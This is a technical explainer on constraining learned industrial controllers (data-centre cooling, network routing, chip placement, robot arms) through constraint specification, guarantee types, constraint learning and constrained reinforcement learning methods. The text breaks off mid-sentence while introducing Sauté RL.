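# Keeping Learned Industrial Controllers Within Their Operating Limits

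## Learned controllers and the limits they work under

A controller reads measurements from a system and issues commands to it. A simple one, such as a thermostat, follows an engineer's rule that the heating should come on below a certain temperature. A learned controller does the same kind of job, but its rule comes from training on recorded data or a simulation. Companies and research groups have built learned controllers for cooling plants, network traffic, chip layout and robots. In all of these, the operator permits some commands and conditions and forbids others. Chilled water must not exceed a certain temperature, a network link can carry only so much traffic, blocks on a chip may not overlap, and a gripper may press only so hard. Together, such limits form the system's operating envelope.

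An engineer can often tell from reading a hand-written rule whether it keeps the system within its operating limits, but nobody can do this with a neural network of many thousands of parameters. Engineers have to secure the limits in other ways: through training, a safety filter that checks the controller's commands, a simpler fallback controller, or testing. Whether any of these is enough depends on the system and on how strong a guarantee the operator needs.

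### Four systems

Cooling accounts for 7 to 30% of a data centre's energy demand, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026). A controller in a server room might read the computing workload and air temperatures, then set the temperature and flow of the supply air, as in *DCoPilot* (2026). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials on larger plants, at a university campus and a mixed commercial building, with an algorithm similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the water temperature at each chiller (the machine that cools the water) and the number of pumps to run. It used about 9% less energy than the existing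 controller at one site and 13% less at the other. However, too little cooling can overheat processors, which then slow themselves down, as Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling control, describes for liquid-cooled AI hardware. Worse overheating can damage equipment.

A routing controller directs traffic over a network of links between distant sites. It reads the state of the links and the demand, meaning how much traffic each site has for each other site, and sets split ratios, which are the shares of each demand that go down each available path. When a link receives more traffic than it can carry, it drops some of it, and customers notice. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators recalculate the split ratios as often as every few minutes. It cites an average swing in demand of 35% every five minutes, while an exact solver needs about 350 seconds on a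 large network, so demand can change substantially before the solver finishes. Speed is therefore the main attraction of learned routing. *NeuroRisk* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a learned optimiser that runs 100 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional solver, with a small loss in quality. However, according to *GATE*, learned solvers do not yet support the fairness objective that many operators use in practice.

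Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google made chip layout a reinforcement learning problem in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The usual task is to place macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, on the chip's surface. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes a controller that sees the partial layout, the connections between blocks and the locations that are still legal, then picks a grid position for the next macro until all are placed. One test case in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) has 532 macros, so a single layout takes 532 decisions. No outside process sets the timing of these decisions. Engineers finish the layout before manufacturing begins, so they can discard a bad one and run the program again, losing computing time and perhaps some days of schedule. The other three controllers act on a running system,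 so by the time anyone inspects a bad decision, it has already caused heat, lost traffic or a collision.

A controller for a robot arm observes the angles and speeds of the joints, and often camera images or force readings. It commands either motor torques or target positions many times a second, too fast for a person to review each command. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give torque as an example of a limit that must never be exceeded, because exceeding it even once can irreversibly damage the hardware. People may also be standing nearby. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add that the robot's behaviour changes with the load it carries, and the controller may not know the load's mass beforehand. Cooling plants mostly don't have this problem.

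### Reinforcement learning and the pull toward a limit

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a rule by scoring the results of its choices. The vocabulary is small. The state is the condition of the system as the controller observes it, here a list of sensor readings. The action is what the controller commands. After each action comes a reward, a number that scores the result; for Luo and colleagues it was the energy that the plant used in the last five minutes, with a minus sign in front. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

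E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E stands for the average over everything that chance might do, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Nothing in this expression mentions a limit. Some learned controllers do without this machinery, especially in routing: *ReWeave* (2025) trains a network to map past demand straight to split ratios that keep the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible. They still have to respect the capacity of every link.

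Learned controllers in industry usually sit above conventional ones. Operators like this arrangement because the conventional controllers already work, the protections around the equipment stay in place, and staff can switch off the learned layer without stopping the plant. At the two sites Luo and colleagues describe, the learned controller chose set-points (target values such as a water temperature), and ordinary control loops in the chillers and pumps worked to reach them. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. The old rule-based controller ran by default at both sites, and it took over again whenever the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Phaidra's controller also sends set-points to the units that distribute coolant, and in a network the learned part chooses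 how to split traffic while the routers forward the packets. Robotics is less uniform, since some policies send target positions to motor controllers and others command the torques directly.

A controller that scores well on its reward can end up close to its limits because, when the reward keeps rising in one direction, the best permitted point is on the boundary. This does not indicate a fault in training. For example, warmer chilled water generally takes less energy to make, so training moves the policy toward warmer water as long as another degree raises the reward, until it reaches the limit. Similarly, rewarding shorter wires moves blocks closer together until they reach the minimum spacing, and a router that gets the most use out of expensive links fills them.

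At one plant where Luo and colleagues ran their learned controller, the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C), measured by a master sensor in the shared pipe. The sensor inside a chiller had drifted out of calibration and read 2 °F higher than the master, so the chiller delivered 43 °F water when its set-point was 45 °F. The controller learned this discrepancy from the data and set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master sensor's reading to 45 °F, exactly the limit. This followed the written rules and saved energy, but it also removed an accidental 2 °F safety margin that nobody had known about.

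How close to a limit a controller can safely run depends on how steady the system is. If the temperature follows a bell curve around its set-point, a set-point exactly at the limit leaves the temperature above it half the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the set-point has to be about 1.2 °C below the limit for 99% of readings to stay under it. With half that deviation, 0.6 °C is enough. Better control is commercially valuable because it allows this smaller margin. Phaidra reports, from its own figures, that its controller cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional loops, and that operators can therefore raise the water temperature. This saves energy, but it uses up part of the margin and makes operators rely more on the controller.

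### Action limits and state limits

The miscalibrated chiller also shows that a limit on the command and a limit on the result are two different things. An action limit bounds what the controller may command. Luo and colleagues give the example a₁ ≤ 42, where a₁ is the temperature set-point of one chiller. A program can compare the two numbers before it sends anything, and if the set-point is too high, it doesn't send it. A state limit bounds what the system may do as a result. Their example is

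max(θ₁, …, θₙ) ≤ 45,

where θ₁ to θₙ are the next n readings of a temperature sensor. Those readings do not exist yet when the controller has to choose. Checking the limit in advance takes a prediction, and the prediction has to allow for weather, for the number of people in the building and for effects of earlier commands that have yet to arrive. One of their controllers worked under 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. They could guarantee the 59. For the 24 they could promise only that the controller would comply if its predictions were right.

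In routing, whether a limit is an action limit or a state limit can depend on what information is available. The rule that the shares of each demand must add up to one, as in *MATE* (2026), is an action limit that simple arithmetic can check. Mao and colleagues require that the total traffic on each link, found by multiplying each demand by the share of it that crosses the link and adding the results, not exceed the link's capacity. Arithmetic can check this too if the demands are known. But measuring the demands, computing the splits and installing them all take time, and the traffic changes in the meantime, so capacity is a state limit for the traffic that actually flows.

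In chip placement, overlap and boundary rules are action limits, and a program can rule out illegal positions before each choice. Engineers learn only from later design stages whether signals will arrive on time through the finished wiring. A robot's torque bound is an action limit when the policy commands torque directly. A limit on the force between gripper and workpiece is a state limit, since the force depends on where the workpiece is and how stiff it turns out to be. Brunke and colleagues observe that engineers typically treat limits on inputs as strict and may allow some slack on states, presumably more because strict state limits are much harder to guarantee than because states matter less.

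### Three strengths of guarantee

"The controller respects the limit" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety requirement. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three strengths of requirement. Let a run last n steps, and let cₜ be 1 if the system breaks the limit at step t and 0 otherwise.

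The weakest guarantee limits the average number of violations over many runs, E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ d, where d is the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues call this form the most common in research on safe reinforcement learning, and Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its having the same mathematical form as the reward. A stronger guarantee is that a run has no violations with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ such as 0.01. The strongest is that no violation occurs at any step, so cₜ = 0 for every t. Adding a penalty to the reward for each violation is weaker than all three, because it discourages violations without guaranteeing any limit on them.

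A controller can satisfy an average guarantee while violating an every-step guarantee by any amount. Suppose an operator allows the temperature in a server hall to exceed its limit 1% of the time on average, which is 14.4 minutes a day. The hall could overheat for 14.4 consecutive minutes every afternoon and the controller would still meet the guarantee. It would also meet the guarantee if the hall stayed within the limit for 99 days and above it for one entire day. Nor does the guarantee limit how far the temperature can rise during those periods. Scores of this type are common. For example, *LC-Opt* (2025), a test suite for liquid cooling, rates controllers partly by the percentage of time that temperatures stay between 20 and 40 °C.

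The meaning of a safety probability depends on the period it covers. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state theirs for a whole run, whereas Brunke and colleagues define theirs for each time step separately. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance of a day without a violation is 0.99 to the power of 288, or less than 6%. Real violations cluster, since a hall that is too hot now will probably still be too hot in five minutes, so the true figure would be higher, though still far below 99%.

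A guarantee on the average number of violations can sometimes be converted into one on the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, because every run with a violation adds at least one to the count. A budget of 0.05 violations per run thus caps the chance of any violation at 5%. The server hall's 1% budget comes to 2.88 violations a day in five-minute steps, which gives no useful cap because a probability can't exceed 1. The conversion is also conservative, so it can rule out policies that would have met the probability limit. Mestres and colleagues stress that the two forms are not equivalent.

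Not every limit needs the strongest guarantee. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves it for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and accepts weaker guarantees where the system can recover or the limit expresses a preference. By that standard, a robot's torque bound must hold at every step, but comfort temperature limits in an office need not. Luo and colleagues likewise treated small violations of their state limits as acceptable. A chip layout must obey every rule in the version that goes to manufacture, but not in earlier versions.

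### What every guarantee assumes

All three guarantees, including the one that holds at every step, depend on a model of how the system responds, measurements of its current condition, and a specified limit. Brunke and colleagues note that, in general, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions in the problem statement.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a guarantee at every step requires of the model. The model can be much simpler than the real system, but the range of outcomes it predicts must include all the safety-relevant behavior of the real system. If the model error, the difference between predicted and actual behavior, goes beyond that range, the proof remains valid but the system is unsafe. Action limits depend least on the model, but they still require the equipment to carry out the commands it receives.

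Measurement errors can also break a guarantee, and they are harder to notice. In the plant with the miscalibrated chiller, the master sensor was taken as the reference. If that sensor had been the faulty one and had read 2 °F too low, the same policy would have supplied 47 °F water while the master sensor, which the limit refers to, showed 45 °F.

Limits can also be hard for people to specify. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in mathematical form. Some of the limits on their first lists were so tight that the rule-based controller already running the plant broke them too.

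## Turning operating limits into constraints

An engineer who hears "don't let the supply water get too warm" knows what to do. A program can test the rule only after someone has settled which quantity it concerns, which sensor measures that quantity, what the threshold is, over what period the rule applies and how much violation the operator will tolerate. The answers together make an inequality, which control engineers call a constraint. Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, gave all their state limits the same form,

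c(sₜ, …, sₜ₊ₖ) ≤ u,

where sₜ to sₜ₊ₖ are the readings from now until k steps ahead, c turns them into one number, and u is the bound. For an upper temperature limit, c picked out the highest reading of one sensor over the next 15 minutes.

The choice of c matters as much as the choice of u. Suppose the upper limit is 45 °F and the next three readings are 44, 44 and 47 °F. These readings break the limit if c is the highest reading, but meet it if c is the average, which is exactly 45 °F. The right choice depends on what the limit protects, so only someone who knows the plant can make it.

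In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) fully specify a limit for a 5G mobile network on a testbed. A setting counts as safe if, with a probability of at least 0.8, it keeps data throughput above 5 Mbit/s and power consumption below 95 watts for 20 time steps, or five minutes. Many plants could not accept a probability that low. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), chemical and other process plants typically need their limits to hold at every time step, during training as well as afterwards.

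Finding the right sensor can be difficult. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) lists inconsistent sensor names and missing descriptions among the main barriers to automated building control. In their own data, Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value, gave physically implausible readings, or used different units from the constants in the constraints. A units error can disable a limit without any visible sign. If the upper limit is 45 °F and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 20 °C (68 °F) passes the check because 20 is less than 45.

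### What the cooling trials ran into

Some of the 59 action constraints were simple ranges. At one of the two sites, for example, each chiller's set-point had to be between 40 and 52 °F, and between one and three condenser pumps had to run. Other action constraints depended on values the facility manager picked. The 24 observation constraints, which this report calls state limits, caused more difficulty, partly because they covered very different periods.

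A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. But the chillers were not to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller had to check that the others could carry the load for that long. The prediction model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team set the number of chillers with handwritten rules instead of the learned model. Choosing the order in which chillers start was even harder because their running time had to balance out over several weeks, so the team left that decision out of the trials.

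Some thresholds moved with other measurements. One temperature, t₁, had to satisfy

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂)))).

The formula starts with a target that changes linearly from l₁ to h₁ as another quantity, o₁, rises from l₂ to h₂. The target stays at l₁ when o₁ is below l₂ and at h₁ when o₁ is above h₂. The formula then adds 3 degrees and caps the total at h₃. The symbols stand for both measurements and values chosen by managers, and these could change over time.

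The formula resembles a common practice in cooling plants of supplying colder water in hotter weather. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, the target falls from l₁ = 50 °F to h₁ = 44 °F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60 to 80 °F, and h₃ = 52 °F. The limit is then 52 °F on a 50 °F day, 50 °F on a 70 °F day and 47 °F on a 90 °F day. If someone swaps l₁ and h₁, the formula gives 52 °F at every outdoor temperature. That still looks like a valid limit, but it is 5 °F too loose on the hottest days.

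The managers' first lists had faults, which the team had to fix while the controller was running. These faults showed up mainly in two ways. Sometimes no action passed all the checks. At other times, the team compared the learned controller's decisions with the old rule-based controller's and found that the old one had taken actions that the learned one would also have taken if the constraints had allowed it. Trane and the team then relaxed the constraints responsible.

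Both signs reveal limits that are too tight, but not limits that nobody wrote down. A missing limit is more dangerous, because a learned controller will use any freedom that saves energy. People guarded against missing limits less systematically, by watching the controller's recommendations. Either Trane or the DeepMind team could switch it off if they were uncomfortable with what they saw.

### When limits contradict each other

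Limits that are each sensible can together leave a controller with no permitted action. Suppose a plant's engineers require chilled water to leave the chillers at 7 °C or more, to stay well clear of freezing. The water must return at 12 °C or less, so that the air handlers can still dry the air. The pumps may circulate at most 45 litres per second. The heat the water removes, in kilowatts, is about 4.2 times the flow times the temperature rise, so the most the plant can remove within all three limits is 4.2 × 45 × 5 = 945 kW.

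On most days the building gives off less heat than that, and nobody notices a problem. On a hot afternoon with 1,000 kW to remove, the plant can satisfy any two of the limits but not all three. It would have to break one by supplying water at 6.7 °C, letting it return at 12.3 °C, or pumping 47.6 litres per second.

One remedy is to rank the limits in advance. If the return temperature ranks last, the controller keeps the other two limits and lets the water come back at 12.3 °C. Engineers only have to agree on the order. The drawback is that the controller will allow any excess in the return temperature, however large, to avoid the slightest breach of the other two limits.

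Numerical penalties allow finer trade-offs. If the penalty for a breach is 10 points per degree on the supply side, 4 per degree on the return side and 1 per extra litre per second, the three options carry penalties of about 3, 1.2 and 2.6 points, and the controller again relaxes the return temperature. But if the penalty for extra flow is 0.3 instead of 1, that option's total falls to about 0.8 points and the controller speeds up the pumps. The result depends on penalty values that few people can supply with confidence. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific values for their constraints, and designed their controller to do without them.

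They handed control back to the old controller instead, then narrowed the list to the conflicting limits and worked out with Trane which ones the plant needed. This is a sensible response to a software fault or a badly written limit. It doesn't help with a real shortage of cooling, since the old controller faces the same 1,000 kW and will break one of the limits too, possibly one nobody would have chosen. For shortages engineers can foresee, ranking the limits seems the better default. They can look for such shortages before a trial by checking that every load the building might produce has at least one permitted action.

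### Margins and server temperature classes

A written limit is usually stricter than the physical one, to allow for sensor error, wrong predictions and the equipment's response time. For servers, the usual reference is the thermal guidelines of the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE). The fifth edition dates from 2021, and since 2024 ASHRAE has been moving its data-centre guidance into an online encyclopedia.

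The ASHRAE guidelines give two ranges for each class of equipment, one allowable and one recommended. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, to which two ASHRAE subcommittee chairs contributed, explains the difference. Manufacturers test that their equipment works throughout the allowable range, although it may start to limit its own power there. The recommended range is narrower, partly to leave a buffer for short excursions such as those after a cooling failure. Both ranges apply to the air entering the equipment, as Mission Critical's *Things Are Getting Hotter* points out, so a sensor elsewhere in the room measures the wrong air.

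Most data-centre hardware belongs to class A1 or A2, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*. The ranges below for classes A1 to A3 come from D-Central's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, a vendor's summary. Electronics Cooling gives the same maximums for A1 and A2. Class H1 covers high-density air-cooled equipment, and its limits come from Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines*.

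| Class | Recommended | Allowable | Buffer at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18–27 °C | 15–32 °C | 5 °C |
| A2 | 18–27 °C | 10–35 °C | 8 °C |
| A3 | 18–27 °C | 5–40 °C | 13 °C |
| H1 | up to 22 °C | up to 25 °C | 3 °C |

The buffer is easier to judge as a length of time. If the air warms by 1 °C a minute after a cooling failure, class A1 equipment running at the top of its recommended range has five minutes before it leaves the allowable range, and H1 equipment has three. A controller that acts every five minutes might not act during those three minutes.

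These figures are guidance, and DCD stresses that operators may set their own ranges, though they should check the server warranties first. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), a US government guide, advises operators to supply air as warm as the guidelines permit. A learned controller will also do this, so an operator who used to run a hall at 22 °C and enters 27 °C as the limit should expect the hall to settle near 27 °C. One way to keep the buffer is to write two constraints, 27 °C with a small tolerance for short excursions and 32 °C with no tolerance.

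### Limits from plain language

Writing constraints by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models to derive them from ordinary sentences. Most methods that use language to guide robots still turn it into rewards, and *From Words to Safety* (2025) counts only a handful that derive safety constraints.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "always below 45" or "after an alarm, eventually stop". Because ordinary wording is ambiguous, the method gives a language model the same sentence several times, groups the formulas that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by how often they occur. This catches random errors but not a misreading that the model makes every time. For example, if a manager says "keep the hall below 27 degrees" and means the hourly average, the model could apply the limit to every single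 reading in all of its formulas, and the method would rank that mistake first.

Even a correctly worded rule is useless without the measurements it refers to. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked four language models whether to allow commands to industrial machines. They built 15 pairs of cases, each with the same command in two machine states that called for opposite answers. For example, "Switch the heater on" was acceptable when a mixing tank was at 40 °C and forbidden when it was at 92 °C.

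Given only the command, one model allowed everything and another denied everything. Adding the written rules didn't help, because the inputs for the two cases in each pair were still identical. When the models also received the machine state, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A conventional program that applied the rules directly got all 15, but the same rules defined the correct answers, so this was not an independent test. The models had only 7 to 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may well score higher, but they would also need the machine state to tell the paired cases apart. For running equipment, the results favour using a language model to draft a rule, having an engineer check it, and using a conventional program to test commands against it.

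### Limits from operating records

Plants also keep years of records, and some designs use past operation as the limit. The method in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) finds the past situations most similar to the present one, averages the commands that worked then, and uses the average to guide the new one. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), which concerns cement plants, applies a penalty that grows as the set-points move away from the historical pattern. The penalty accounts for how quantities varied together, so it also applies to unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

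Both designs keep a controller close to where the plant has already run safely, but they don't find the actual limit. Records of safe operation can't establish it by themselves. If the supply water has always been between 42 and 45 °F, the records are equally consistent with a limit of 45, 48 or 52 °F. Records from an automatic controller can be especially uninformative. In the data that Luo and colleagues had from the rule-based controller, many of the settings never changed.

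To infer more about the limits, a method has to assume something about why the operators kept to the states they did. Inverse constraint learning assumes that they were trying to maximize a known reward within the limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. The second revises the guess to best separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visited. The method therefore treats a state as probably forbidden if the policy gains reward by going there and the expert never went there.

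*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves a version of this inference. If the expert's behaviour was the best possible within the limits, any alternative that would have earned more reward must break a limit. The method learns a model of the system from safe records, generates small variations on what the expert did, and treats those predicted to earn more reward as examples of violations.

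In simulation, this worked better than earlier methods, but not perfectly. For a running robot with a position limit of −3.0, a simpler variant that was given the form of the limit estimated it at −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, and Zhang and colleagues link the error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. When the full method also had to learn the limit's form, controllers trained with the learned limit still broke the four-legged robot's actual limit in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for the main earlier method.

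The assumption that existing controllers behave optimally is doubtful in industrial plants. In the cooling trials, the old controller used a constant set-point for the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The learned controller usually chose a lower value, and the plant as a whole used less energy. A method that assumed the old controller was optimal could have inferred a limit at the old value and prevented this improvement.

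*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) shows that, even with optimal demonstrations, a method can prove a state unsafe only if every other state on the alternative path is already known to be safe. The provably unsafe states therefore lie within one time step of known safe ones, and anything deeper in the forbidden region remains a guess. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the learned constraint represents the set of states from which the system can no longer avoid failure, called a backward reachable tube. That set depends on the equipment as well as on the rule, so a constraint learned with one set of pumps may be wrong for another.

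The alternative is to try settings that the records don't cover. In the 168 hours of data that Hammar and colleagues collected from their 5G testbed, the processor allocation varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, out of a possible range of 0.3 to 3. Learning the boundary accurately then took several trials that broke the requirements. The data already covered the full range of another setting, a threshold for moving users between cells, and the method needed almost no unsafe trials for it.

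Hammar and colleagues' method chooses its trials using a map of which quantities in the network affect which others. In a simpler simulation, it needed about 6 unsafe trials, while two standard reinforcement learning methods needed more than 60,000. Those two methods were looking for a good policy, though, not for the boundary of the safe region. An operator can rule out unsafe trials by requiring complete confidence that each one is safe before it runs, but the method may then take longer to learn the safe region. Hammar and colleagues suggest running the trials on a testbed or in a detailed simulation to avoid affecting customers.

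## Training a policy under constraints

With the limits written as inequalities, engineers can build them into the training itself, so that the policy learns to stay inside them. The usual way to state this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides its reward rₜ, each step has a cost cₜ, often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that

maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

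subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

In the second line, J_c is the expected cost and d is its budget. A plant with several limits has a cost and a budget for each limit.

This constraint limits an average, which is the weakest of the three kinds of guarantee, and it also discounts later violations. Discounting is an odd way to treat safety, because with γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a violation one day from now counts for only about 6% as much as a violation now. Benchmarks therefore usually report the undiscounted total for each run, and the examples below do the same. Each run is one day in a server hall, each five-minute step above the temperature limit adds 1 to the total, and the budget is three such steps a day, or about 1% of the day's steps.

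If the system is small and its model is known, a linear programme can solve the problem exactly. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and reward and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies. This method doesn't scale to large systems, because even a cooling plant with 50 measurements, each rounded to ten levels, has 10⁵⁰ states.

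In the exact solution, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose one policy never overheats the hall, and another uses less energy but overheats it for six steps a day. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between them gives an average of three steps a day, which is exactly the budget, and uses less energy on average than following the cautious policy every day. The hall still overheats for twice the budgeted number of steps on half of the days, which the constraint allows because it limits only the average.

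### Fixed penalties

The simplest training method subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises r − λc for some fixed weight λ. Any reinforcement learning method can then train the policy. The weight sets how much reward is worth losing to avoid a violation. If r is minus the energy used in kilowatt-hours and c is 1 for each overheated step, λ = 100 means that avoiding one overheated step is worth up to 100 kWh of extra energy use.

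Nobody knows beforehand which penalty will lead to three overheated steps a day, and there may be no such penalty. For example, if every overheated step saves 100 kWh, the best policy is to overheat the hall all day when the penalty is 99 kWh per step, and never when it is 101.

A policy's behavior can change abruptly with the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay within a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated this constraint heavily. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks and found that the best weight depended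 heavily on the task. They then retrained with the weight that suited each limit. On four navigation tasks with two limits each, the final policies still exceeded the limit on average in four of the eight cases.

A penalty also has no effect until a violation happens. Until the policy has overheated the hall, its data doesn't distinguish a risky set-point from a safe one. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) saw this in two navigation tasks in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. All four methods they tracked during training clearly exceeded the budget, because the robot had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it. Every method in this section that learns costs from experience has this problem, which is a strong reason to train in simulation, where overheating damages nothing. Even in simulation, some violations are too rare to learn from. If the hall overheats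 only when a heatwave coincides with a pump failure, and the simulation never combines the two, the policy can't learn from the penalty for that case, however large it is.

### Lagrange multipliers

Lagrangian methods let training find the price. They alternate between improving the policy on r − λc and updating λ, which is now called a Lagrange multiplier, by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

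The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, and η sets how fast λ changes. The table shows three updates for the server hall, with d = 3, η = 10 and λ starting at 0.

| Update | Overheated steps a day (J_c) | Excess over budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | +10 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 2 | 7 | +4 | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 140 − 10 = 130 |

Suppose the right value of λ is 100, at which the best policy overheats the hall for exactly three steps a day. The first update sets λ to 100, but the policy has not yet adapted, so the next measurement is still over budget and λ rises to 140. By the third update, overheating is under budget, but λ is still too high, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious and wasting energy. Since overheating can't fall below zero steps, λ can drop by at most 30 per update. Eventually λ falls below 100, overheating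 becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so the update is a form of integral control, which swings around its target when poorly tuned. They took their remedy from the same field, adding a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds when the cost is rising. With a proportional weight of 20, the three measurements in the table would give multipliers of 300, 220 and 110. The multiplier is high while the cost is high and returns close to 100 as soon as the cost falls.

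Oscillation remains a problem. In the tests reported in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it kept most of the algorithms from finding a consistently safe policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces it with a more elaborate controller for λ, though so far only in simulation. Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so that overheating can be penalised more heavily in a hall that is already warm. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillation worse without some form of stabilisation, partly because a network that learns large multipliers near a hazard may also apply them to safe states nearby.

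An operator who wants no violations can't just set the budget d to zero. J_c − d is then never negative, so λ can never fall, and one unlucky run early in training permanently raises the penalty for violations. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested a budget of 0 instead of the usual 25, and the Lagrangian methods failed to reach a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training, and λ's inability to fall probably contributes to the instability.

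### Constrained policy optimisation

In a Lagrangian method, only the final policy is supposed to meet the budget. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep every policy during training close to meeting it. The method runs the current policy to collect data, then uses the data to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. Among the changes that keep the predicted cost within budget and stay inside a trust region, it picks the one with the largest predicted gain in reward. If no such change exists, it takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

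The trust region limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old policy's. It caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, at δ. The method needs this cap because its estimates come from states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, where the estimates may be wrong.

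Achiam and colleagues proved how far over budget one update can go:

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the most that the new policy could change the expected future cost, in any state, by choosing a single action in place of the old policy. If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the square root is about 0.141, multiplying by γ gives 0.140, and dividing by (1 − γ)² = 0.0001 gives an excess of about 1,400. But if the cost of each step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 100, so even a policy that broke the limit at every step would satisfy the bound.

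Reducing the excess to 1 with the same γ and ε would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues knew that a version with strict guarantees would take impractically small steps, and offered their method as an approximation to that version. The bound also omits the error in estimating costs from a limited number of runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on this method, still has both weaknesses.

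In practice, constrained policy optimisation does far better than its theoretical bound guarantees. In the 2017 experiments it held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method overshot and undershot it. But Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. The argument for using constrained policy optimisation therefore depends on its test results, as it does for Lagrangian methods, because the theorem adds little at these settings.

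### Remaining budgets and bad days

A policy that sees only temperatures and loads can't tell whether the hall has already overheated three times today or not at all, although it ought to be much more careful in the first case. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step it becomes

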